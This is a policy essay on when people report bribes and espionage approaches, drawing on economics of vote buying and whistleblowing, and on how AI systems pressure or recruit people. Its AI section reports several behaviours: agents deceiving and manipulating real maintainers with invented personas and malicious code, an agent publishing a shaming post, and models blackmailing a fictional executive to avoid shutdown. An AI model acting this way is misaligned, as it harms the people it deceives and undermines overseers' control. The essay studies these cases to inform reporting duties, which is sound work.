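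The organization can also replace the people the briber has approached. Jimmy Hoffa, the president of the Teamsters union, stood trial in Nashville in 1962. A juror told the judge that an acquaintance had offered him $10,000 to vote to acquit, and the judge excused the juror. The judge later replaced two more jurors after hearing evidence that their families had been approached. The jury still failed to agree on a verdict, but in 1964 another jury convicted Hoffa of jury tampering.

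Replacing a juror wastes whatever the briber has spent on that person and forces him to start again with someone else. Replacement works less well if he needs only one person. A single stubborn juror can prevent a conviction, so Hoffa could have benefited from one unreported bribe.

### Accepting because everyone else will

Publicity can defeat a simpler offer, in which the briber pays 1 for any yes vote and adds no bonus for a decisive one. An official whose vote would be decisive gains 1 and loses 10 by voting yes, so she should refuse. She should accept only if she expects the result to be the same however she votes.

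If each official expects the others to accept, all five accept, and the briber again pays only 5. But if the officials know that exactly two have accepted, the other three will refuse, because a third acceptance would cause the loss. The result therefore depends on what the officials believe about one another, and a report that reveals who has accepted can change those beliefs.

Hoffa seems to have understood how much jurors' beliefs about each other matter. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an economics paper on bribing committees, draws on the testimony of Edward Partin, a Teamsters official who informed on Hoffa. According to that account, Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury. A juror who believed this would think her own vote mattered less, and might sell it for less.

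Economists first studied this kind of problem in business contracts. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) gives the example of a monopolist with 100 customers and a rival that needs 15 of them to survive. If the monopolist gets 86 to promise not to buy from anyone else, the rival can't enter the market. A customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, even though all of them would be better off with a second seller.

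Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined this analysis in 2000. They separated cases where customers sign only because they fail to coordinate from cases where the seller makes unequal offers, treating some customers well to exploit the rest. In their reply, Rasmusen and his coauthors accepted the improvement and stressed that such contracts are profitable only under limited conditions.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in an experiment also called *Naked Exclusion*, tested the effect of letting buyers talk to each other. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, communication made the seller less likely to shut out its rival and led it to offer better terms. When buyers could talk, a seller who could make them different offers was more likely to shut out the rival than one who had to make them all the same offer. According to the working-paper version of the study, sellers also used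 divide-and-conquer offers more often when buyers could talk.

The experiment was about sales contracts, so it gives only indirect evidence about bribes. Still, it suggests that a security office should ask for the exact terms of an offer. If the payment depends on what colleagues do, telling the committee to stick together probably won't be enough. If the briber claims that everyone else has already agreed, the office may be able to stop him by showing that they haven't.

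### Exposure grows with the number approached

The earlier calculation about phishing emails also applies to bribes. If each of n people reports with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If people report 30 percent of approaches, five approaches will lead to at least one report 83 percent of the time. Approaching more people makes votes cheaper but increases the risk of exposure.

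If a single report stops the vote and the briber pays only if the firm wins the contract, his expected gain depends on how much the contract is worth to him.

| Officials approached | Total paid if he wins | Chance that nobody reports | Expected gain if the contract is worth 60 | Expected gain if it is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 34 percent | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 percent | 13.4 | 47.1 |
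| 5 | 5 | 17 percent | 9.2 | 32.8 |

Approaching four officials is enough to ensure that no vote is decisive, so approaching a fifth only adds risk. Four is the best number for the less valuable contract. For the more valuable one, he should approach only three and pay them in full, because secrecy is worth more to him than the savings. If exposure also cost him 20, he would expect to lose money on the less valuable contract however many officials he approached.

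Ordinary espionage is different because the recruiter may need only one person to agree. If each target agrees with probability a, and any report ruins the whole operation, his chance of getting at least one recruit without exposure is

(1 − r)ⁿ − (1 − r − a)ⁿ

With a at 10 percent and r at 5 percent, the recruiter does best to approach ten people, which gives him a 40 percent chance of success. If r rises to 30 percent, he does best to approach only two, and his chance falls to 13 percent. Approaching five would lower it to 9 percent. A high reporting rate can therefore protect even people the recruiter never approaches. An AI system that could easily approach thousands of people would face the same limit, provided one report was enough to stop it everywhere.

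One report rarely ends a whole recruitment effort, because a recruiter who uses a different cover for each target can lose one cover and keep using the others.

The 83 percent figure also depends heavily on officials deciding independently whether to report. Suppose that in half of all offices everyone trusts the security staff and has a 60 percent chance of reporting, while in the other half nobody ever reports. The average rate is still 30 percent, but five approaches within one office lead to a report only about half the time. Officials might also stay silent because they assume that a colleague will report. And a careful recruiter chooses people who seem unlikely to tell anyone. If that lowers the reporting rate to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report among five falls to 41 percent.

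### Noise that hides who reported

Suppose the committee's chairman is working for the briber and threatens to ruin the career of anyone who talks. He can't read the reports, but he can see whether investigators arrive. If they come only after a report, he will know from their arrival that somebody has talked.

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel find that an organization that responds too readily to reports can stop people from making them, because its response helps the wrongdoer target his threats. The organization can protect people who report by responding less predictably.

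For example, suppose the chairman will punish an official if an investigation follows. If investigators always act on her report and never act without one, reporting raises her risk of punishment from zero to 100 percent. If they investigate 80 percent of the committees where someone reports and a random 20 percent of the rest, reporting raises her risk from 20 to 80 percent. Silence protects her less in the second case, so his threat is less likely to stop her from reporting. The drawback is that investigators ignore some true reports and examine some honest committees.

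An organization can also add noise to the answers people give. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested this with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. According to a summary on the research site VoxDev, they surveyed 2,245 workers about harassment by their direct supervisors, and randomly assigned them either direct questions or a noisy method called hard garbling. Hard garbling records a fixed share of "no" answers as "yes", according to Heath's slides on the paper. A worker whose "yes" leaks can then plausibly say they answered "no" and the computer changed it.

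Reports of threats rose by 45 percent from a base of 9.9 percent. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290 percent from 1.5 percent, and reports of sexual harassment by 271 percent from 1.8 percent, so both roughly quadrupled. In a later abstract, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues report that neither building rapport with the workers nor removing the details that identified their teams increased reporting. The noise may have worked better because it protected workers even if they didn't trust the people asking. Some workers may also have answered less carefully, so the increase may not all be previously hidden harassment.

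By extension, a government department could use the same method to ask its staff whether anyone has tried to recruit them. Suppose 50 of its 1,000 employees have been targets, everyone answers truthfully, and the survey turns 20 percent of the "no" answers into "yes". It records 240 yeses, made up of 50 real ones and 190 false ones. Because the department knows the rate of noise, it can work backwards to the real number:

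(240 − 200) / 0.8 = 50

It can't tell who those 50 people are, since only 21 percent of the recorded yeses are real. That makes the survey safer for someone who fears losing her clearance, as long as the department never sees the original answers. But the survey can't replace a contact report, because it doesn't identify the recruiter or show what he wants.

### Holding reports until they match

Someone may also stay silent because she fears being the only one to report. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes letting people leave a report with a trusted third party, who passes it on only after receiving a set number of reports about the same person. The paper focuses mainly on sexual harassment but also suggests using the idea for whistleblowing. In 2014, Marginal Revolution's *Conditional assurance contracts for reporting sexual assault* described Callisto, a reporting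 system based on this principle that a nonprofit was building for college campuses.

Ayres and Unkovic give two reasons why people don't want to be the first to report. A lone accuser is easier to discredit or punish, and she may be unsure whether what happened to her was harassment. The second reason applies especially well to recruitment, because a target often can't tell whether a generous consulting client is a spy. A matching report from another target would give her a reason to take her suspicion seriously.

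An escrow can also make each report more credible. People who use it don't know whether anyone else has reported, so a second report is unlikely to copy the first unless the two people have talked.

But some reports in escrow will never be matched. If five targets each have a 30 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least two reports is 47 percent, compared with 83 percent for at least one. So about 52 percent of targets would have to use an escrow that requires two reports for it to do as well as direct reporting. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want people to keep the right to report directly, even after they have put a report in escrow.

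Offenders can also adapt. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models someone who faces a severe punishment if convicted. Each extra victim increases his risk, so he has a reason to stop at one. Victims then have less reason to expect support from others, and their reports can become almost useless as evidence. One remedy in the model is a milder punishment. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) finds a similar problem when a court adds up several accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offense.

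A recruiter who wants secrets and needs only one source can avoid an escrow that requires two reports by approaching one person at a time. The briber who wants the scanner contract can't avoid it that way, because he needs three committee votes and so has to approach at least three officials.

In the United States, a confidential deposit would probably not satisfy SEAD 3, which requires covered individuals to report to their agency as soon as possible. Holding back the whole report would also delay a warning to other targets. A better design for espionage cases might give the security office the recruiter's company name, messages and account details at once, but withhold the target's name until a second report arrived. The office could then warn other officials without knowing who had reported first, although the details of the offer might still identify that person.

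## What is known about AI systems approaching and pressuring people

AI systems now play a part in some approaches. A human recruiter may use AI to write messages or run false profiles. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, may pressure someone whose help it needs to finish the task. An AI system may also seek human help for aims its developer did not intend.

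Human recruiters' use of AI is well documented, and there are detailed accounts of two incidents in which AI agents pressured real people. Evidence about AI systems with aims of their own comes almost entirely from tests involving fictional people.

### Human recruiters who use AI

AI developers can often see what people type into their models, and some publish reports on the misuse they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, whose users drafted emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. In the drafts, the users presented themselves as a Hong Kong firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting and offered paid consultations. They praised the recipient's career in the public sector, promised bonuses but stayed vague about the work, and tried to move the conversation to a video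 call.

The defense analyst's client approached her in much the same way. One of the accounts also asked for help installing software that swaps faces on live video. If recruiters can use such software convincingly, a video interview will no longer be good evidence of a recruiter's identity.

OpenAI found no evidence that any target had replied, and could not tell whether the users had sent the emails. It had the same difficulty with an earlier network, described in its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Those users, also probably in China, posed as journalists and consultants. They had ChatGPT translate an offer of $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy, as well as offers to pay for classified documents. OpenAI traced only nine X accounts and one website to the network, which seems to have received few replies.

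In both networks, people chose the targets and decided what to ask for, while the model mostly wrote, translated and polished text. Fluent writing still helps a recruiter, because clumsy English used to be a warning sign. Security Affairs' *Google*, a news article on Google's findings, makes this point about phishing. It also reports that a North Korean group whose members pose as corporate recruiters used Google's Gemini model to profile valuable targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes productivity gains in researching targets and deceiving people. A recruiter who works faster can approach more people, but won't necessarily persuade a larger share of them.

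Some users have posed as admirers rather than employers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that made up American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a real influencer who criticized the United States. They were trying to shape public opinion, not obtain secrets, but a recruiter could flatter a target in the same way before asking for anything.

The best example of AI talking to targets directly comes from fraud. OpenAI reports that scammers, very likely in Cambodia, placed social media advertisements aimed at young Indonesian men. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, a messaging service. There, human operators used ChatGPT alongside automated messages to build trust and then demand money. The scammers' notes suggest that they dealt with hundreds of men at a time and made thousands of dollars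 a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, also lists a romance-scam bot among its case studies.

A foreign service could similarly leave the first weeks of a friendship to a chatbot and bring in an officer once the target seemed promising. The fraud case shows that scammers have automated part of the work, but it provides little evidence of how well the same approach would work against people with security training.

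Another group of scammers undermined reporting. They posed as lawyers who could recover money victims had lost to earlier scams, and used ChatGPT to produce fake confidentiality agreements that would discourage victims from seeking outside help. They also impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. On one fake website, the button for filing a complaint led to the scammers' Telegram account. People who look for a place to report only after they are approached could therefore report to the scammers by mistake.

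These are all cases that developers caught, so they give little idea of how common such uses are. Recruiters can also switch to models that no outside company monitors. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The reports also described other operations that used AI models running on the operators' own machines, and tactics such as impersonating American officials to intimidate critics.

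Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Like OpenAI's reports, it is limited to operations that the developer found. None of the public case studies discussed here establishes that a recruiter used AI to obtain secrets from a particular insider. That may be because such attempts rarely work, or because a developer sees the draft messages but almost never learns what happened next.

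### An agent that attacked a volunteer's reputation

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he turned down a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded with a link to a blog post in which it accused him of prejudice, according to a software developer who covered the dispute on his own blog (Willison, 2026).

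The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked to its post instead of his account. The pressure did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth making, whoever had written it.

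The person running the agent later came forward anonymously. They said they had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, had left it mostly alone, and had not seen the post before it went up. When the agent told them about other people's comments, they usually replied with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". In a file describing its personality, the agent was called a programming god and instructed not to stand down. The file contained no instructions to harm anyone.

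Nobody can check this account, because its author is anonymous and has not published a full log. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction and a 25 percent chance that a person was behind it, either because the operator ordered or approved it (20 percent) or because a human was pretending to be an AI (5 percent).

The operator also said they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A developer looking for misuse might therefore have noticed nothing. The agent published its attack on Shambaugh for anyone to read, so there was no secret approach for Shambaugh to report. Recruiters of spies can send their messages privately, and a security office can't find those by reading what is public.

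### An agent that invented people to win an argument

A more serious case became public in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to complete the exercise by planting malicious code in a real open-source project.

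The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people online, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When a GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent rewrote its history and claimed to have included it by accident. According to The Record, it also arranged more fake endorsements, timed to look like independent opinions. Such endorsements can mislead because people usually trust several strangers who agree more than they trust one.

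It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Seventeen of the actions involved Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If each run used only one model, 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (about 21 percent) and 1 of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (about 3 percent) included at least one such action.

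Some of the actions targeted other AI systems, so these rates don't measure how often the models pressured people. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind. That agent was more successful at enlisting other agents than at enlisting people.

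The agent had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid deceiving them. In several runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that the people were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. It also does not know how likely such behavior is outside these unusual test conditions.

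The public account comes largely from the organization that ran the test. AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American, but it has said it intends to have the incident reviewed by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

The maintainer's refusal stopped the code, but AISI found out because its own security team noticed data leaving its systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff shut down all the runs within an hour. The people the agent had deceived presumably didn't know that a British government institute was running it, so they could only report the accounts to GitHub and could not warn the one organization able to stop the agent at once.

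As far as is known, neither maintainer was offered money or asked for secrecy, so these were not recruitment approaches in the usual sense. The agent in AISI's test relied on deception instead. If the maintainer had believed its invented supporters, he or she would have helped the agent without knowing there was anything to report.

### Blackmail in an invented company

The agents in these two cases were working on tasks people had given them. An AI system might also seek human help for an aim of its own, such as avoiding replacement. The best-known evidence that a model might threaten someone for such a reason comes from Anthropic's June 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*.

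Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by giving each control of an email account at an invented company. In the main version, the model had instructions to pursue a goal that the company was abandoning. It then read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

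The researchers designed the scenario to elicit blackmail. They placed the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Real offices have far more distractions and more people to appeal to. The executive was fictional, so the test can't show whether a real person would have given in, ignored the threat or called a security office.

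The models may have noticed that the scenario was artificial. In a version that instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it committed blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and about 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This suggests that the model was not just playing along with an obvious fiction, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not explain its behavior. Explicit instructions against such behavior reduced the same model's blackmail rate in the main scenario from 96 to 37 percent.

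In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticized research on scheming by AI models more generally. They compared it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human abilities into the animals' behavior. They called for proper control conditions and clearer theories. Their criticism is a good reason not to conclude from the blackmail tests that a model wants to survive. The model may instead be continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine. The distinction would matter less to an executive who received a real threat, because the model could expose his affair either way.

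Anthropic has reported that the models it has released since autumn 2025 almost never resort to blackmail in these tests. Training may have solved much of the problem, but the models have also become better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognize a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A low rate of blackmail in a familiar scenario is therefore only moderate evidence of how a model would behave in a real office.

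There is no publicly documented case of an AI system recruiting a real insider for its own aims. The agent in AISI's test came closest, since it pressed someone with the authority to approve code, but it was trying to complete its assigned exercise. Because so many people use these systems, the lack of a known case is somewhat reassuring. It is less reassuring about private approaches, because targets may not realize that an AI system is writing to them, and may not tell anyone if they do.

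### How persuasive AI systems are

To get an insider's help, an AI system would have to persuade that person to give it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people whom the persuaders tried to influence. The researchers released the study in June 2026 and later added a follow-up.

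In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far the human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how many points further the AI systems moved it.

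| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | Lead of the AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI system that had beaten them reduced its lead but did not eliminate it. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

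The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI systems gave. They replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people could barely tell when a persuader's claims were false.

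This matters for an AI system that pretends to be human. The defense analyst would soon find her client strange if he answered every message instantly with 300 words of facts. He would have to write shorter messages and reply more slowly, which would lose him the measured advantage over the best humans. He would still be about as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and the same system could hold thousands of such conversations at once.

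Persuading someone about a policy is also different from getting them to act, which the fourth experiment tested. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than that same comparison group.

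The study's results can't show how many people an AI system could persuade to betray a secret. Giving away part of a small bonus is legal, admirable and almost free of risk, and no participant had to deceive an employer, break a promise or risk prison. The participants had also chosen to take part in paid online research, and their persuaders were strangers. A recruiter spends months becoming a friend, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system that is more persuasive than strangers may not be more persuasive than people the target already knows and trusts.

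Most of the effect faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Fading influence would matter a good deal to a recruiter who needs a source for ten years, because he would have to keep renewing the target's commitment. It would matter less if he needed only one act. An analyst who had sent him the internal telephone directory could not get it back if she changed her mind a week later, and she would have something to hide. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with an AI system would maintain or strengthen its influence.

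### Agents that hire people

An AI agent may not need to persuade anybody if it can pay for help. Software has been able to post small jobs for people since 2005, when Amazon opened its Mechanical Turk marketplace. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had helped the model use the site, so the test showed that it could deceive a worker, but not that it could arrange the job alone.

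RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, is designed for AI agents to hire people for tasks in the physical world, such as collecting a package or attending an event. A *Wired* reporter who offered his services there struggled to find paid work, and the tasks he found were mostly publicity for AI companies. The number of people who sign up is therefore a poor measure of how many agents are hiring. An agent's human operator may also have chosen the task it posts.

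There is no public evidence that an agent has used one of these services to obtain protected information. The risk is that each worker would see only one harmless errand. Like the analyst's trial report on regional trade, the errand might give no hint of its purpose, so even a conscientious worker could have nothing to report. The company running the site would be more likely to notice something suspicious because it could see every errand a client had paid for.

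## What a duty to report inducements from AI systems would require

An inducement from an AI system is an offer, threat or personal appeal by the system that would lead a person to act against a duty they owe. For example, if an AI system offers an engineer money to switch off a security log, a rule could oblige her to report the offer. Someone who runs a harmless-looking errand for an AI agent would have nothing to report. By December 2026, several governments had passed or proposed laws on reporting dangerous behavior by AI systems, but these laws place the duty on companies.

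### What the law already requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to frontier developers, which train general-purpose AI models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face civil penalties of up to $1 million for failing to report.

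Most inducements would not count as critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. A model that openly offered an engineer money to disable a monitor might not qualify, because the offer might involve no deception. If the engineer refused, it would be even harder to show that the risk had risen. The threshold is also high in practice. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said it did not cover the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents.

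New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses similar definitions. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers will have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and GovAI says OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. The act also requires developers to design systems so that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This helps an employee contacted by a law-abiding company's chatbot, but a recruiter who hides his own identity is unlikely to disclose that his chatbot is an AI.

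As of September 2026, the United States had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behavior, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

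Employees who speak up have some protection. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an internal channel where these staff can report anonymously and get monthly updates on the company's response. A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in the Congress elected in November 2026 might support such protections and mandatory incident reporting.

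California may expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown, under proposals announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The proposals would also cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

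None of these laws or proposals requires a person to report being approached by an AI system. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports. A developer could order its staff to report inducements, though SB 53 does not require developers to do so.

SEAD 3 comes closest to such a duty. It predates all of these laws, and its clause on attempts to obtain secrets is not limited to human recruiters. If the defense analyst's consulting client turned out to be a chatbot and asked her for a classified document, she would have to report it. The clause would not cover an engineer at an AI company who has no clearance, and the company's most valuable secrets may not be classified.

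### The AI as insider and the AI as recruiter

Security researchers have mostly applied the lessons of espionage to a different problem, that of the AI system itself as an untrustworthy insider. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who abuses an organization's trust in ways that could do harm, and argue that the definition applies equally well to AI if "entity" replaces "person". They had made the same case in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI.

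*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the American government, which now runs AI models on classified networks. Such a model has authorized access to secrets and could leak them, sabotage work or blackmail someone. Most rules on insider threats refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover AI models. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, recommend testing models in the settings where they will be used, monitoring them continuously, and tightening controls so that a model that evades the tests and monitoring still can't do harm.

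The risks from AI models and human staff differ more than Pistillo and colleagues suggest when they call them "functionally indistinguishable". An organization can put a model through thousands of fake approaches before giving it access to anything, and can record everything it does afterwards, but it can't do either with an analyst. But a model has no career to lose, so the threat of losing a clearance can't deter it.

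An AI recruiter reverses the roles, because the human has the access and the system needs the human to use it. Martin and Mercer suggest confidential channels where staff can raise concerns about an AI system that behaves oddly, which would be equivalent to coworker reports. A report of an inducement is a contact report, because the person describes what a system said to her and what she did about it. She may have to admit a mistake, as the analyst would.

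The same AI system can be an insider and act like a recruiter. Martin and Mercer describe an AI that persuades a manager to widen its access by claiming it can't do its job otherwise. The system is an insider because it already has some access, and it acts like a recruiter when it persuades the manager to give it more.

Who runs the AI system affects who else can see the approach. An employer that runs the system can keep a record of the whole conversation, so a report mostly helps the employer know where to look. But if a stranger uses an AI system to message an employee's own phone, the employer has no record, and a report is as useful as it is against a human spy.

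### Who would have to report

SEAD 3 covers people because of their access, and a duty for AI should too. It should apply to those who can widen a system's permissions, switch off its monitoring or copy its weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). Covering everyone who uses AI systems would bring in most office workers, who have little that a system could use.

SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who maintains the servers may fall outside that group, yet could be more useful to an AI system than anyone on the safety team. A duty to report inducements should cover such technicians. It should also cover contractors, as SEAD 3 does.

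Some people whom an AI system might try to recruit have no employer who could impose a duty to report. Many people who maintain open-source software are volunteers, including some who decide whether to accept code from strangers. They could use a public reporting address, but no employer could discipline them for failing to report.

### What would trigger a report

Most of SEAD 3's early triggers concern relationships, and they don't transfer well to AI systems. An employee who asks a chatbot about his back pain every evening has a recurring contact that involves personal information. If that were enough to require a report, he would have to report his ordinary use of the chatbot every day.

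Requests are no better as a trigger, because AI systems make them constantly. A coding assistant may ask for permission to read another folder dozens of times a day, usually because the task requires it. Suppose a company's staff have 500,000 exchanges a day with AI systems and report everything that meets the trigger. The shares below are invented.

| What staff must report | Share of exchanges | Reports a day | Reading time at 10 minutes each |
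|---|---|---|---|
| Any request for more access | 1 percent | 5,000 | 833 hours |
| Any suggestion to get around a rule | 0.1 percent | 500 | 83 hours |
| An inducement to break a rule | 0.001 percent | 5 | 50 minutes |

Even a trigger that only one exchange in a thousand meets would produce 500 reports a day, enough to occupy ten people full-time. In 44 days, this company would generate as many reports as DCSA received from the whole cleared defense industry in fiscal 2025. Nearly all of them would be false alarms. Restricting the duty to the 2 percent of staff with power over the systems would reduce the number to 10 a day, if those staff use AI as much as everyone else.

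Many of these reports would also have the same cause. If an update makes an assistant suggest skipping security checks, hundreds of people may see the same suggestion at about the same time. Matching reports are therefore weaker evidence against an AI system than against a human recruiter, because two people who report similar remarks from copies of one model may have found only a flaw in that model. But the developer can correct the flaw for everyone at once.

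The duty to report also can't depend on the target knowing that the recruiter is an AI, since an AI recruiter is unlikely to admit it. If the duty covered only approaches from AI systems, targets would have to guess whether it applied, just as SEAD 3 leaves employees guessing about a contact's nationality. It is simpler to require targets to report the inducement, whoever made it, and let the security office investigate the sender.

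The trigger would then be an offer, threat or personal appeal combined with a request to break a rule. It has the same weakness as SEAD 3's clause on elicitation, because a system could spend weeks on praise and harmless favors before asking for anything improper. An earlier trigger would catch more of these approaches, but at a company where everyone works with AI all day, it would also catch a lot of ordinary conversation. A better compromise is to require reports only of the late, clear cases and invite people to forward anything else that seems odd, without penalizing them if they don't.

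### Who should receive the report

A defense contractor's security office has no stake in protecting a foreign recruiter, but an AI developer has a stake in the system its employee reports, especially just before a launch. The report may also create legal work. Under New York's rule, it could give the company enough information to start the 72-hour clock, so a manager might prefer not to receive it.

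In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting incidents. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimizing conflicts of interest. They also want companies that deploy models to report incidents, since a developer often can't see what happens when others run a model whose weights are public.

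An outside body would help with both problems. It could take a report that an employee doesn't trust her company to handle, and connect reports from several companies that use the same model. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Boeing employees each noticed safety hazards but could not show how widespread the problem was, because they didn't know of one another. Developers may worry that reports will reveal trade secrets, but Wilson and colleagues argue that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret, even if the method behind it is, and that employees can give any necessary secrets to the authorities alone.

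California's public reporting mechanism could become that body, but it is designed for critical safety incidents. An employee who had refused a bribe from an AI system would struggle to explain why the incident qualified as one.

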